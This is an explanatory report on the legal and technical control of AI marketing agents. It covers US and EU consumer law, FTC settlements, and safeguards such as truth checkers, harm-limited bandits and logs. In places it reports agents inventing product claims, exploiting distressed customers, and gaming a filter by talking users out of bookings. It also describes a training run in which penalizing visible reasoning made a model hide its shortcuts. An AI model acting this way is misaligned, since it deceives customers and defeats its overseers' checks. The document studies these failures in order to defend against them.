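A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. In a letter asking regulators to act on scam ads, Consumer Reports (2025) argues that this test covers harm by third parties if a company could have stopped it but took no reasonable steps to do so. The letter cites dozens of FTC cases against companies that failed to protect customers' data from attackers.

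Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. A loop that cost a million customers two dollars each could therefore be unfair in the US, though it would probably fall outside the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation. But emotional harm doesn't ordinarily make a practice unfair under the FTC statement, so most of what is wrong with frightening cyclists wouldn't count.

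The FTC applied the same approach to AI in July 2026, when it proposed a policy on AI systems that steer people away from the truth. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the proposal lists several possible motives, including profit, and treats them all the same under the law. The FTC is mainly concerned with undisclosed ideological aims, but it argues in part that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim for truthful and accurate answers. That reasoning would seem to cover the airline assistant that recommended a voucher to a customer short of money because its operator wanted vouchers promoted.

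Section 5 doesn't authorize monetary relief in the way that the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) does, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FTC Seeks Comment on Updates to Negative Option Marketing Rule*. ROSCA, a 2010 law on online subscriptions, requires sellers to disclose the terms before taking billing details, get informed consent, and provide a simple way to cancel. Companies that break it may have to pay refunds and civil penalties, but to get penalties the FTC must show that the company knew or should have known it was breaking the rules.

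If the bicycle shop's agent invents a battery life, a first federal case would probably end in an order to stop, though the FTC can also seek refunds for plainly dishonest conduct by a slower route. If the agent hides the cancel link for the maintenance plan, the shop could owe a penalty as well as refunds, even though every word on its website is true.

### What the companies' own tests proved

The case most like a persuasion loop is the FTC's 2022 complaint against Credit Karma, a personal finance company. Credit Karma told people they were "pre-approved" for credit cards, but the FTC alleged that for many of these offers, almost a third of applicants were turned down. The company had run A/B tests comparing "pre-approved" with wording that promised only excellent odds, and more people clicked on "pre-approved". It agreed to pay $3 million.

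An agent optimizing for clicks would have made the same choice. The test result helped the FTC because it showed that the false wording changed what people did and that the company knew this.

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed in December 2022 to pay $245 million over its purchase screens. (A separate $275 million penalty concerned children's privacy.) The FTC alleged that confusing button layouts let players buy things with a single press, sometimes while only trying to wake the game from sleep mode or preview an item. Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. The FTC also said Epic ignored more than a million complaints and repeated warnings from its own employees, and used internal testing to make its cancel and refund features harder to find.

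The Epic case rested on unfairness, so the FTC didn't need to identify a false statement. Players lost money they hadn't agreed to spend and couldn't easily have avoided the loss. The same reasoning would apply to a page an agent arranged by trial and error.

Amazon's settlement was about ten times as large. The FTC sued in June 2023, alleging that the company had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to leave. Joining took one or two clicks, while cancelling online took at least six, across four pages with fifteen options. Amazon's staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. In September 2025, a few days into the trial, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It admitted no wrongdoing, but the judge had already ruled that it broke ROSCA by taking billing details before disclosing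 Prime's terms.

The FTC published messages it had found in Amazon's files. One described driving subscriptions as "a bit of a shady world", and another called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". The FTC also alleged that executives had slowed or rejected changes that would have made cancelling easier because they hurt profits. Business Insider, which obtained internal documents in 2022, reported that cancellations had fallen by 14 percent at one point after Iliad's launch, which would have looked like success on a dashboard.

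All three cases ended in settlements, so most of these allegations never went to a full trial. The cases are still good evidence of what the FTC considers worth pursuing and what companies will pay to settle.

### When an agent ran the tests

If the FTC investigated the bicycle shop, the text of an email would be the easiest thing to prove, provided someone had kept it. An agent that writes a separate email to each subscriber could send thousands of versions, and the one that misled a particular customer might survive only in that customer's inbox. It would also be fairly easy to establish whether the text was misleading if the records included the product data the agent had when it wrote the email.

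The agent's test results would be less useful than Credit Karma's. Credit Karma compared two phrases, so the difference in clicks showed how many more the false one drew. The shop's twelve drafts differ in many ways at once and go to 100 people each, so nine clicks on one draft are almost no evidence of any single claim's effect. A platform that pooled thousands of tests could estimate a phrase's effect precisely, but it may never have had a reason to do so.

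The hardest part is proving what a company knew. Employees at Amazon and Epic noticed that something was wrong and said so in writing. If an agent does their work, no employee notices the problem or writes an email that investigators can later use as evidence, and the owner can truthfully say that they never saw the text. The three settlements didn't need to resolve whether a company "should have known" something that was in its agent's prompt, next to the false claim.

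The agent's logs might also provide evidence, since many models write out their reasoning. An investigator who found "create urgency" in a log would quote it. But training can teach a model to justify its behavior, as it did in Williams and colleagues' experiments, and statements of concern for cyclists in the log would help the defense. Test results and product data are more reliable evidence than a model's explanation of why it wrote something.

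The FTC seems to value such records. Its order against Credit Karma required the company to keep its research on customers' behavior, including A/B tests, recordings of visits to its website, and studies that tracked people's eye or mouse movements. A business under no such order may have little reason to keep rejected drafts for years. Deleting them also removes the best evidence that an agent chose a false claim because it drew clicks, and not because the model was careless.

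### Rytr and the makers of writing tools

Regulators could target the shop, the company that sold it the agent, or the developer of the underlying model. The FTC has changed its position on toolmakers.

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a feature that generated customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC filed a complaint alleging, as Mondaq quotes it, that the reviews contained "specific, often material details" unrelated to what the user had typed in. These details were invented, much like the silicone, but a review is also supposed to report a customer's experience. The resulting order barred Rytr from selling a service for generating reviews.

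Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented, joined by Melissa Holyoak. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, summarizes the argument that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that people couldn't avoid, and that a tool with many uses doesn't meet that standard just because some customers could use it to deceive. Ferguson also warned that punishing the developer would discourage innovation.

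The dissent has some force, because someone who has bought a bicycle light might use the same feature to turn rough notes into a readable review, and can correct any invented details before posting it. The counterargument is that a tool that makes up material details, and can produce reviews faster than anyone could buy the products, is much better suited to writing fake reviews. How strong the case was depends largely on how people used the feature.

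Ferguson became chair in January 2025, and by the end of that year the FTC had set the order aside. It concluded that the original case didn't satisfy Section 5 and unduly burdened AI innovation. According to Mondaq, the FTC reopened the matter on its own initiative, which it appears to have done only once or twice before in the past two decades.

This complicates any risk tier based on legal exposure. A reviewer who assessed the same review-writing feature in late 2024 and again a year later would have found a large drop in legal risk, even though the risk to someone reading a fake review did not depend on who chaired the FTC.

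### Answering for an agent

As chair, Ferguson has been much firmer about the companies that use AI. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he rejected the idea that a business is shielded because its agent seems to act independently. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) likewise reports that businesses can't abdicate responsibility when an agent goes wrong. Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

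This is consistent with the Rytr dissent, in which Ferguson objected to punishing a toolmaker for what customers might do with its product. His view fits naturally with holding the customers responsible instead, which would make the bicycle shop the first to answer.

The shop's case is harder than this example, because the owner told the agent to get clicks and never told it to mislead anyone. Under Section 5 that probably makes no difference, since the shop published the email and intent isn't part of the test. Intent could matter more under other laws. Zweifel-Keegan describes testimony by Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, that US hacking law is poorly equipped to deal with agents because the main statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally.

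Ferguson was responding to security incidents, not advertising. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that summer, and the FTC had reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR. His speech also does not bind courts. But it shows clearly how the FTC's chair reads existing law, and a marketing company would be unwise to plan on a more lenient reading.

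A tribunal in British Columbia has heard the opposite argument. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that they could claim a bereavement discount after the flight. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and in 2024 ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the sum is small, but its reasoning is hard to fault. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the passenger had no reason to trust one part of the site over another.

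Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need logs showing who authorized a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits were enforced. The shop's logs would show that the owner asked for clicks and allowed the agent to send emails, perhaps up to a set number. But an agent can mislead people without exceeding its permissions, so the logs would also have to include what the emails said and the facts behind it.

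### Optimizing other people's ads

On 24 September 2026, the day before Ferguson's remarks, the FTC (2026) asked for public comment on advertising systems that help spread impersonation scams, in which criminals pose as a government agency or a real business. The notice, quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026), says platforms "profit from optimizing online ads for third parties", whether or not those parties are legitimate. Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* reports the complaint that tech companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk".

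The platform's software sends a fake ad to more people because the ad performs well, which makes it the closest match here to the shop's agent. So the FTC is asking whether a company should answer for deception that its optimization spreads but nobody at the company wrote.

The notice is only an early request for comment. *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule* (2026) reports that the announcement proposed no specific changes to the rule and that the FTC could choose some other action. Comments were due by 30 November, according to PolicyRisk's *FTC Extends Watch on Shady Mortgage Ads for Consumer Protection*. Such notices may not produce a lasting rule. The law firm Kelley Drye (2026) recounts that a 2019 notice on subscriptions took about five years to become a final rule, which a federal appeals court then struck down.

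The FTC's existing impersonation rule dates from 2024. Impersonating a business already violated the FTC Act, but the FTC explained at the time that the rule lets it seek refunds and civil penalties. Extending the rule to platforms could therefore make optimization expensive for them, though it would not affect a shop that advertises under its own name.

### Europe's current rules

The EU's main law on marketing, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have. As in the US, nobody has to prove intent. Even factually correct information can be misleading if the way a trader presents it is likely to deceive.

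Some of the bicycle shop's problems clearly fall under this law. The directive's list of practices that are always unfair includes falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush people into a decision, which describes the resetting countdown timer. When authorities assess whether a practice is aggressive, they must consider whether the trader has put up onerous or disproportionate barriers to ending a contract, which fits the pale gray cancel link.

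Amazon's Prime cancellation process shows how differently the EU and US systems can work. In July 2022, after complaints from consumer groups and talks with the European Commission and national authorities, Amazon let Prime members in the EU cancel in two clicks. It paid no fine. Americans waited longer for a simpler process, but the US case ended with billions of dollars in penalties and refunds.

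The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, goes further for online platforms. Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. In December 2025 the European Commission used it against X, the social network, in its first decision penalizing a company under the DSA. X gives a blue checkmark to people who pay, without meaningfully verifying who they are, and the Commission found that users were likely to take the mark as proof of identity. It fined X €120 million for this and two other breaches, about two years after opening its investigation.

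The design of X's checkmark deceived people without a false statement. But Article 25 wouldn't apply to the bicycle shop, which isn't a platform. The article also excludes practices that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. A directive takes effect through 27 sets of national laws, whereas a regulation applies directly. The Blog suggests that enforcement is the real reason for the change, since the Commission can itself enforce only rules that apply directly.

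Article 10 of the proposal would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. Unlike the DSA's ban, it would apply to every trader with an online interface, including the bicycle shop.

The proposal also lists ten dark patterns that would be illegal in all circumstances. Examples include fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision (Domínguez de Olazábal, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, 2026), as well as false claims that a product is almost sold out (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs*, 2026).

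An agent that searches for whatever works can find tactics that a fixed list doesn't cover. When Williams and colleagues filtered out false booking confirmations, their chatbot learned to talk users out of booking. The proposal offers some protection against this, because the Commission could add patterns to the list without a new law, the general ban would cover designs that aren't on it, and Article 29 would prohibit conduct that undermines compliance with the new rules. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the power to update the list but argue that this power should extend to the whole blacklist, not just the digital part.

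Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for using an app every day, and some interactions with AI. Companies would mostly have to let users turn these features off. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered having them off by default but rejected this, partly because it could disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In the public consultation, 58 percent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred that users opt in.

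The proposal also mentions AI agents, but these seem to be agents that act for shoppers. Domínguez de Olazábal describes rules on agents "acting on people's behalf", and Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, calls them shopping agents. An agent that writes a shop's ads works for the seller, so it would fall under the ordinary rules for traders. The shop would answer for the agent's emails and web pages as if a person had designed them.

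The European Commission could fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for large cross-border violations. In coordinated cross-border cases, national authorities would have to be able to fine companies at least 4 percent of their turnover in the countries concerned. Neither figure would normally apply to a shop that sells in only one country, and its fine would depend on national law.

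#### Objections to the proposal

Companies and campaigners object for opposite reasons. According to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission before the proposal that existing law already addresses these harms. The think tank grants that this argument has "surface appeal", because the DSA and the AI Act overlap with the proposal. X's case shows the limits of this overlap, since a ban on deceptive platforms doesn't cover deceptive shops.

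Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the digital rights group EDRi, has nearly the opposite complaint, that the proposal leaves people to protect themselves from practices that companies design and test. An off switch could become another cookie banner, an annoyance that companies later cite as a reason to weaken the law. Companies might also defend a manipulative feature by claiming it was acceptable because users could turn it off.

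Critics also disagree about the new wording on vulnerable customers, which would protect people affected by a "specific misfortune or circumstance" only if it is grave enough to impair their judgment. Sibony and colleagues welcome it because it recognizes that someone's situation can make them vulnerable, not just age or disability. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the threshold is too high, because financial pressure, tiredness or loneliness can change how anyone responds, and companies can detect these states and adapt to them.

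The experiments with hidden sales targets favor the second view, since most of the models exploited distress or money trouble. A waiter who is short of cash this month may still have sound judgment. The impact assessment's preferred option included a broader ban on personalized ads that exploit vulnerability, but according to the Blog, the article on advertising did not include that ban.

The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions on it. Its rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force. The Digital Services Act took just under two years from proposal to entry into force, and the AI Act took a little over three. At those speeds, the Digital Fairness Act would start to apply between late 2029 and early 2031.

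### Illegal but rarely caught

Domínguez de Olazábal says that consumer law often already prohibits dark patterns, but they have spread anyway. US figures are consistent with this. The law firm Cooley reports in *FTC Issues New Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Negative Option Marketing* (2026) that between January 2025 and March 2026 the FTC started five cases over subscription practices and approved six settlements. An FTC notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the main targets since 2019, including Amazon, Adobe, Uber and Instacart. By comparison, the 2019 survey of shopping websites found dark patterns on about 1,200 of them. Many of those sites weren't breaking the law, and state officials and private lawyers also bring cases, but the FTC is clearly unlikely to take action against a small shop.

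Suppose the hidden cancel link earns the bicycle shop €10,000 a year, the chance of being caught in that year is 1 percent, and the fine is €20,000. The expected fine is €200. For the honest page to be more profitable, the fine would have to exceed €1 million or the chance of being caught exceed 50 percent. If risk tiers were based on expected punishment, the link would be rated as a €200 problem, although the shop's members lose €10,000.

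Deterrence also depends on someone weighing the fine against the profit. Amazon's executives could do that, but the shop's owner doesn't know that the link has moved. A larger fine can help only by giving the owner a reason to check, and an expected cost of €200 a year doesn't justify spending much time on it.

Enforcement is slow even against the most visible companies. Amazon settled 27 months after the FTC sued. In that time, an agent working at the pace in AGNT Labs' note would have written at least 29,000 texts, and any misleading ones would have reached customers long before a court could rule on them. Customers often don't complain, either. The FTC (2026) warns that many people don't report scams, and a watch case made of the wrong plastic is much harder to notice than a scam.

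Enforcement could improve. The law firm A&L Goodbody reports that cross-border investigations by EU consumer authorities are increasing year on year, and the new proposal would give the European Commission investigative powers of its own. Regulators could also use AI to check thousands of websites, though this would work better on public pages with visible tricks than on emails, personalized offers and chatbots.

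### Lawful manipulation

Better detection wouldn't help with content that breaks no law. On a plain reading of current rules, the shop's examples would probably fare like this:

| Content | US | EU |
|---|---|---|
| False claim that a watch case is silicone | Deceptive | Misleading |
| "New rules for bike lights", when nothing has changed | Probably deceptive | Probably misleading |
| Countdown timer that resets | Deceptive | Always unfair |
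| Cancel link hidden on a help page | Probably breaks ROSCA | Probably aggressive |
| True headline about cyclists killed after dark | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |

The last row reflects a deliberate choice. Under the First Amendment, the US government can restrict truthful, non-misleading advertising for lawful products only if the restriction directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. Few people would want an official to decide how frightening a true statement about road deaths may be. The proposed European ban on manipulative interfaces might not cover an email's subject line either, because the ban concerns how traders design and run an interface, and a subject line is just text.

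The mild sign-up page in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment is a harder case, and an agent optimizing for conversions could easily produce one like it. The page more than doubled sign-ups, but a company could answer an unfairness claim by noting that about three-quarters of people still avoided signing up. Regulators might reply that the design plainly caused the increase, and the new European ban would strengthen their argument.

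A broad ban on manipulation could close the gap, and some would say lawmakers should pass one, but people might not be able to tell in advance what it covered. Philosophers still disagree about how to define manipulation, so a shop owner can't be expected to know which definition applies to a newsletter. A cautious owner might stop testing subject lines and go back to vague ones, even though testing also finds clear ones. Large companies could afford lawyers to argue about what the ban covers. Ferguson similarly objected in the Rytr case that if a tool's maker is liable for every bad use, the good uses disappear too.

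This argument is strong against punishing people under a vague standard, but weaker against banning specific tricks such as fake scarcity, which no honest business needs. It also doesn't imply that lawful content should go unchecked. Legislators have to write rules that are fair to every advertiser, while the shop's owner only has to decide whether they would be happy to send an email under their own name. They can reject the headline about dead cyclists because they find it unpleasant, without defining manipulation or proving that anyone was harmed.

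## Which safeguards work without a person approving every change?

An owner who can't read every email can still limit what the agent learns, what it measures, what it may send and when it must stop. Researchers have tested a few of these limits on marketing text. Others are proposals or come from other kinds of software.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training on reasons as well as results | Exaggeration, some pressure | Tested on headlines with human raters |
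| Clickbait penalty during writing | Exaggerated style | Examples only |
| Delayed metrics | Falsehood or pressure that customers come to regret | One field test, on notifications |
| Approved-claims list | False statements about the product | Proposed |
| Limits on personal data | Targeting of vulnerable people | Proposed |
| Bandit with a harm limit | Any harm the agent can count | Proposed for this use |
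| Automated truth check | False statements | Tested in simulations, with gaps |
| Sampled human review | All three, if the sample is well chosen | Common practice, little tested |
| Logs and stop rules | Failures already under way | Used for chatbots, untested here |

### Teaching a model why headlines work

In *Why it Works*, Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025) looked for a way to train a model on headline tests without teaching it clickbait. The latest version of their paper, *From What Works to Why It Works*, uses 23,437 headlines from A/B tests. Sudhir (2026) says in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* that the headlines come from the Upworthy archive and that the team also collected the articles they were written for.

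Sudhir compares two headlines for an article about the death penalty. One gave the $3 million cost of an execution and got 19 clicks from 3,017 views. The other, which ended with "But This?", got 26 clicks from 2,974 views. Sudhir credits the framing with a 38 percent higher click-through rate. But if the two headlines were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time. A model trained on such pairs therefore learns partly from noise.

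The standard way to train on pairs like this is direct preference optimization (DPO). As *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) explains, DPO needs no separate reward model like AdLlama's. For each pair, training reduces

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l))])

where w is the winning text and l the losing one, π₀ and π are the probabilities that the starting model and the trained model give a text, β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The loss falls as winners become more likely than they were at the start and losers less likely. If "shocking" appears slightly more often in winners, the model can reduce its loss by using the word more, whether or not the story is shocking.

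That is roughly what happened. Standard fine-tuning raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7 to 43.7 percent. Some stories are shocking, but probably not nearly half of them. Fine-tuning also increased other hyperbole and narrowed the model's vocabulary. The odds of "shocking" rose about 110-fold, which corresponds to a reward advantage of 4.7β in the formula for ideal training. The earlier examples of misleading text assumed advantages of 2β and 4β, so those assumptions were plausible.

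To fix this, the researchers gave the model explanations to learn from along with the results. They used a reasoning language model to generate possible explanations for why the winners in small batches of pairs had won, such as that they focused on one person or included details that mattered to the audience. The researchers kept an explanation only if it improved the generated headlines across the whole training set, and then searched for the best combination. They then fine-tuned the headline writer with those explanations included in its input. They describe β as limiting how far the model moves and the explanations as limiting the direction.

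Human evaluators preferred the guided model's headlines in 38 percent of judgments and the standard model's in 31.5 percent, and favored neither in the rest. The guided model also produced less clickbait and hyperbole and kept more of its vocabulary, although the training didn't target any of these directly. None of the alternatives tested, including human expertise, a model's untested ideas and a direct penalty on clickbait, improved every measure.

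The gains were largest when there was little training data, which is encouraging for small businesses. But the reported gains are in style and preference, and less clickbait doesn't necessarily mean fewer false claims. The method could also approve a bad explanation, such as "Readers click when they fear a fine", which might well improve the headlines by the researchers' measures. Curiosity gaps are among the paper's examples of useful explanations.

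However, the explanations are ordinary text. An owner could read them once after each round of training and delete any they disliked, which is far easier than working out from a model's weights what it has learned. A useful test would be to delete "fear of a fine" and check whether the model stops using it.

Narrow vocabulary can cause a different problem when each reader gets a separate headline. According to *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (2026), earlier research found that when a reader's profile is unclear, a DPO-trained model tends to commit to one interest, often the wrong one, or fall back on repetitive patterns. A subscriber who once bought a child's helmet might get months of emails about children's safety.

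### Restraining the model as it writes

A business that rents its model usually can't retrain it, but it can sometimes adjust how the model chooses its words. Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait*, designed a system that does this. They think a headline may legitimately highlight an emotion that the facts imply, but becomes clickbait if it arouses fear or outrage out of proportion to those facts. This is close to Noggle's test of whether an emotion fits the situation.

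In their system, a language model proposes possible next words and two smaller models score the headline that each would produce. The score for a word y is

ln p(y) + λ₊S₊ − λ₋S₋

Here p(y) is the language model's own probability for the word, S₊ measures the engaging features the operator wants, and S₋ is the estimated probability that the headline is clickbait. The operator sets the strength of the encouragement with λ₊ and the strength of the penalty with λ₋.

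Aperstein and colleagues show examples with λ₋ set to 0, which applies no restraint, and to 1. At 1, even a word that raises the clickbait estimate from 0 to 100 percent loses only 63 percent of its weight, so a model that strongly favors dramatic wording will often still use it. Given a plain report that Lockheed Martin had won a $450 million contract, the system set to 1 wrote "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" The headline written at 0 was milder, just a question about what was behind the investment.

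No readers rated or clicked on the rewritten headlines, so the examples are the only evidence about them. The clickbait scorer did almost perfectly in its own test, but that test used Reuters headlines and clickbait versions written by GPT-4o-mini, which are probably easier to tell apart than real drafts. A stronger penalty might make the headlines less dramatic, but the scorer still couldn't check facts such as whether the contract was lucrative, because its only input is the headline.

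### Counting what happens later

The agent could measure its emails by refunds, complaints, unsubscribes or return visits as well as clicks. Refunds are most likely to expose a false claim that buyers can check, and unsubscribes are more likely to show that a newsletter has become unpleasant. Neither is much use for detecting a falsehood that customers never discover.

These signals arrive slowly. If the bicycle shop gives customers 30 days to return a light, an agent that waits for refunds can finish about 12 rounds a year, while one that counts clicks can finish several a day. They are also rare. Suppose a friendly email loses 0.2 percent of its recipients and a frightening one loses 0.4 percent. By the same sample-size formula as before, the shop would need about 11,700 recipients for each email to detect the difference, but it has only 4,000 subscribers.

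Facebook's experience with notifications suggests how long a test may need to run. In a post reproduced by *Analytics at Meta* (2023), Meta's data scientists describe an experiment in which some users got only a few notifications. Usage fell at first and then, "little by little", started to recover. The team ran the experiment for a year, and by then people with fewer notifications were using Facebook more. If the test had stopped after a month, the version with more notifications would have looked better.

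The experiment shows that a delayed metric can reverse the result of a quick one. Waiting for that metric meant Meta had to accept lower usage for months without knowing whether it would recover. The experiment is evidence about interruptions rather than deception, though, and extra time on Facebook isn't necessarily good for the user.

A cheaper safeguard is to let the agent use clicks from week to week but keep a holdout group, a random set of subscribers who get only plain emails written by a person. With 400 people in the group, the shop could detect a rise in six-month unsubscribes from 10 percent among them to about 15 percent among everyone else. That would be enough to detect the loss of a quarter of the audience, which didn't show up in the click-through rate in the earlier example. The shop could also detect the combined effect of many small changes, each too small to show up in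 a test of one email.

### Limiting what the agent can send

An approved-claims list contains every factual statement the agent may make about a product, each with a source and an expiry date. The shop's list might include the manufacturer's claim that a light runs for 14 hours. The agent would choose entries by number and the software would insert the approved wording, so the model would never write the figure. This would block the invented silicone claim and the 40-hour battery life, and the expiry date would block an old discount.

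Putting the list of approved claims in the prompt would be much weaker than enforcing it. El and Zou's models and the Old Bailey prosecutors were told to be truthful, yet both invented things. Even a strictly enforced list wouldn't catch "New rules for bike lights: is yours legal?", which makes no claim about the product. It might also allow the statistic about dead cyclists, because it is true.

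A stricter option is to have a person approve a fixed menu of complete emails, from which a bandit algorithm chooses. In Meta's email experiment, which came close to this, people reviewed only 50 texts for 5.1 million recipients. But each new menu needs another review, so the agent can't keep rewriting its most successful emails overnight.

To prevent targeting of vulnerable people, the shop could withhold individual purchases, clicks and messages from the agent and send everyone the same email. The emails would be less relevant, since people who already have lights would keep getting ads for them. A chatbot is harder to restrict because customers tell it about their troubles. Before launch, the shop could test its chatbot with the matched messages from the audit of hidden sales targets, comparing the advice it gives to pairs of customers who differ only in whether they are short of money.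 It should repeat the test whenever it changes models, because the differences between models in the audit were large.

#### A bandit with a limit on harm

Bandits can also work under constraints, such as a fixed budget. For misleading content, the obvious constraint is a limit on regretted clicks. One version of the problem is

maximize Σ wₖcₖ, subject to Σ wₖhₖ ≤ H

where wₖ is the share of views that headline k gets, cₖ is its CTR, hₖ is the number of regretted clicks per view, and H is the most the owner will accept. The shares add up to 1.

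This version has a serious flaw. It limits only the average rate of regretted clicks, so the algorithm can still show a misleading ad to some viewers. In the bike-light example, the accurate headline gets 700 regretted clicks per million views and the misleading one gets 10,000. If the owner sets H at 2,000 per million, the best solution gives the misleading headline 14 percent of the views, which raises the average to the limit.

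A better rule is to exclude any headline whose own hₖ exceeds H. The misleading ad then gets no views, however many clicks it attracts. This rule also works when many regretted clicks go undetected. An agent that counted satisfied clicks had to detect about 65 percent of regretted clicks to prefer the accurate headline, but with H set at 2,000 it would need to detect only a little over 20 percent.

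The agent doesn't know hₖ in advance, so it has to be cautious about new headlines. LOLA, Ye and colleagues' bandit, has no limit on harm. A designer could add one by estimating the most harm each headline could plausibly do and excluding any headline whose estimate exceeds H. The bandit could start from a language model's predicted complaint rates, as LOLA starts from predicted CTRs. If the predictions are good, this might screen out some bad drafts before anyone sees them.

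It takes a lot of data to show that a rare harm is below a given rate. If n people receive an email and nobody complains, the true complaint rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the shop would need to email 3,000 people, three-quarters of its list, without a complaint. A large platform could apply this constraint, but the shop would do better with a fixed menu.

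An average across everyone can also hide severe harm to a few people. A limit for each group would help, but only if the operator can identify the groups and each is large enough to measure. A group that makes up two percent of the shop's list, for example, has 80 people, which may be too few.

### Checking content before it goes out

An automated truth check compares each draft with the product data and blocks unsupported claims. It gives the agent more freedom over wording than an approved-claims list does. But the checker is usually another language model, and it makes mistakes. In El and Zou's study, GPT-4o sometimes gave different results when it checked the same sales pitch more than once. A business could run the check several times and block anything flagged even once, but this would also produce more false alarms.

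A bigger problem is that the agent copies its most successful drafts, which all come from those that passed the checker. Suppose that out of 1,000 drafts, 10 state a false fact and 10 mislead by implication. A checker that catches 95 percent of the false facts and 20 percent of the misleading implications flags about 12 drafts and passes about 8 that mislead by implication. If misleading implications get clicks, the agent copies them, and some weeks later 1,000 drafts might include 2 false facts and 30 misleading implications. The checker would then flag about 8 drafts and pass about 24 misleading ones. Seeing fewer flags, the owner might conclude that the agent had become more honest.

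These numbers are invented, but Williams and colleagues' chatbot did something similar. When a filter blocked its false bookings, it began talking users out of booking. Training a model directly on the checker's verdicts makes the problem worse, because the model can learn to write whatever the checker accepts.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a related small training run that wasn't part of any production model. The training penalized shortcuts that the model discussed openly in its written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

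In a comparable run where the scoring process couldn't access the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about as frequent throughout, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The extra shortcuts might have come with training anyway, but there is no sign that the penalty reduced them.

A shop owner could make the same mistake with an agent's logs by penalizing the agent whenever its reasoning mentions frightening customers. The reasoning might then become more pleasant while the emails stayed the same. It would be safer to judge the emails and read the reasoning only for information.

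The business should also have a second checker examine a sample of sent emails, without letting its verdicts affect which drafts the agent keeps or what it learns. If the main checker flagged fewer emails while the second flagged more, the agent would probably be exploiting the main checker's weaknesses. Two checkers built on similar models may miss the same problems, so people still need to read some of the emails.

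### Reading a few, and knowing when to stop

Sampled review works best if people choose texts by how many customers they reach. In the bicycle shop's campaign, the winning email goes to 2,900 of the 4,000 subscribers, counting its test group, so a person who reads only that one of the twelve drafts sees what nearly three-quarters of subscribers will receive. It also makes sense to read any email that wins by an unusually wide margin, because a trick that works is likely to produce one.

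Human reviewers can catch pressure that a fact-checker would miss, such as a frightening headline. But they get used to gradual change, so some of the emails they review should come from the agent's first weeks, with the dates removed. If they consistently prefer the older emails, the newsletter has probably drifted.

Random sampling often misses harm to a small group. If 2 percent of a chatbot's users are vulnerable, a random sample of 20 conversations has a 67 percent chance of including none of them. Reviewers should take a separate sample of conversations in which customers mention distress, illness or money trouble. The trained detectors from the audit of hidden sales targets could help select these conversations.

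These reviews depend on logs, which should record rejected drafts as well as published ones, along with views and clicks, the product data the agent had, the model version, and any changes to the settings. Counting words in the published texts would catch some kinds of drift. After the standard training in *From What Works to Why It Works*, a sample of 50 headlines would contain "shocking" about 22 times, up from typically once at most before training. Counting how many different words the agent uses would reveal this drift even if nobody had thought to look for "shocking".

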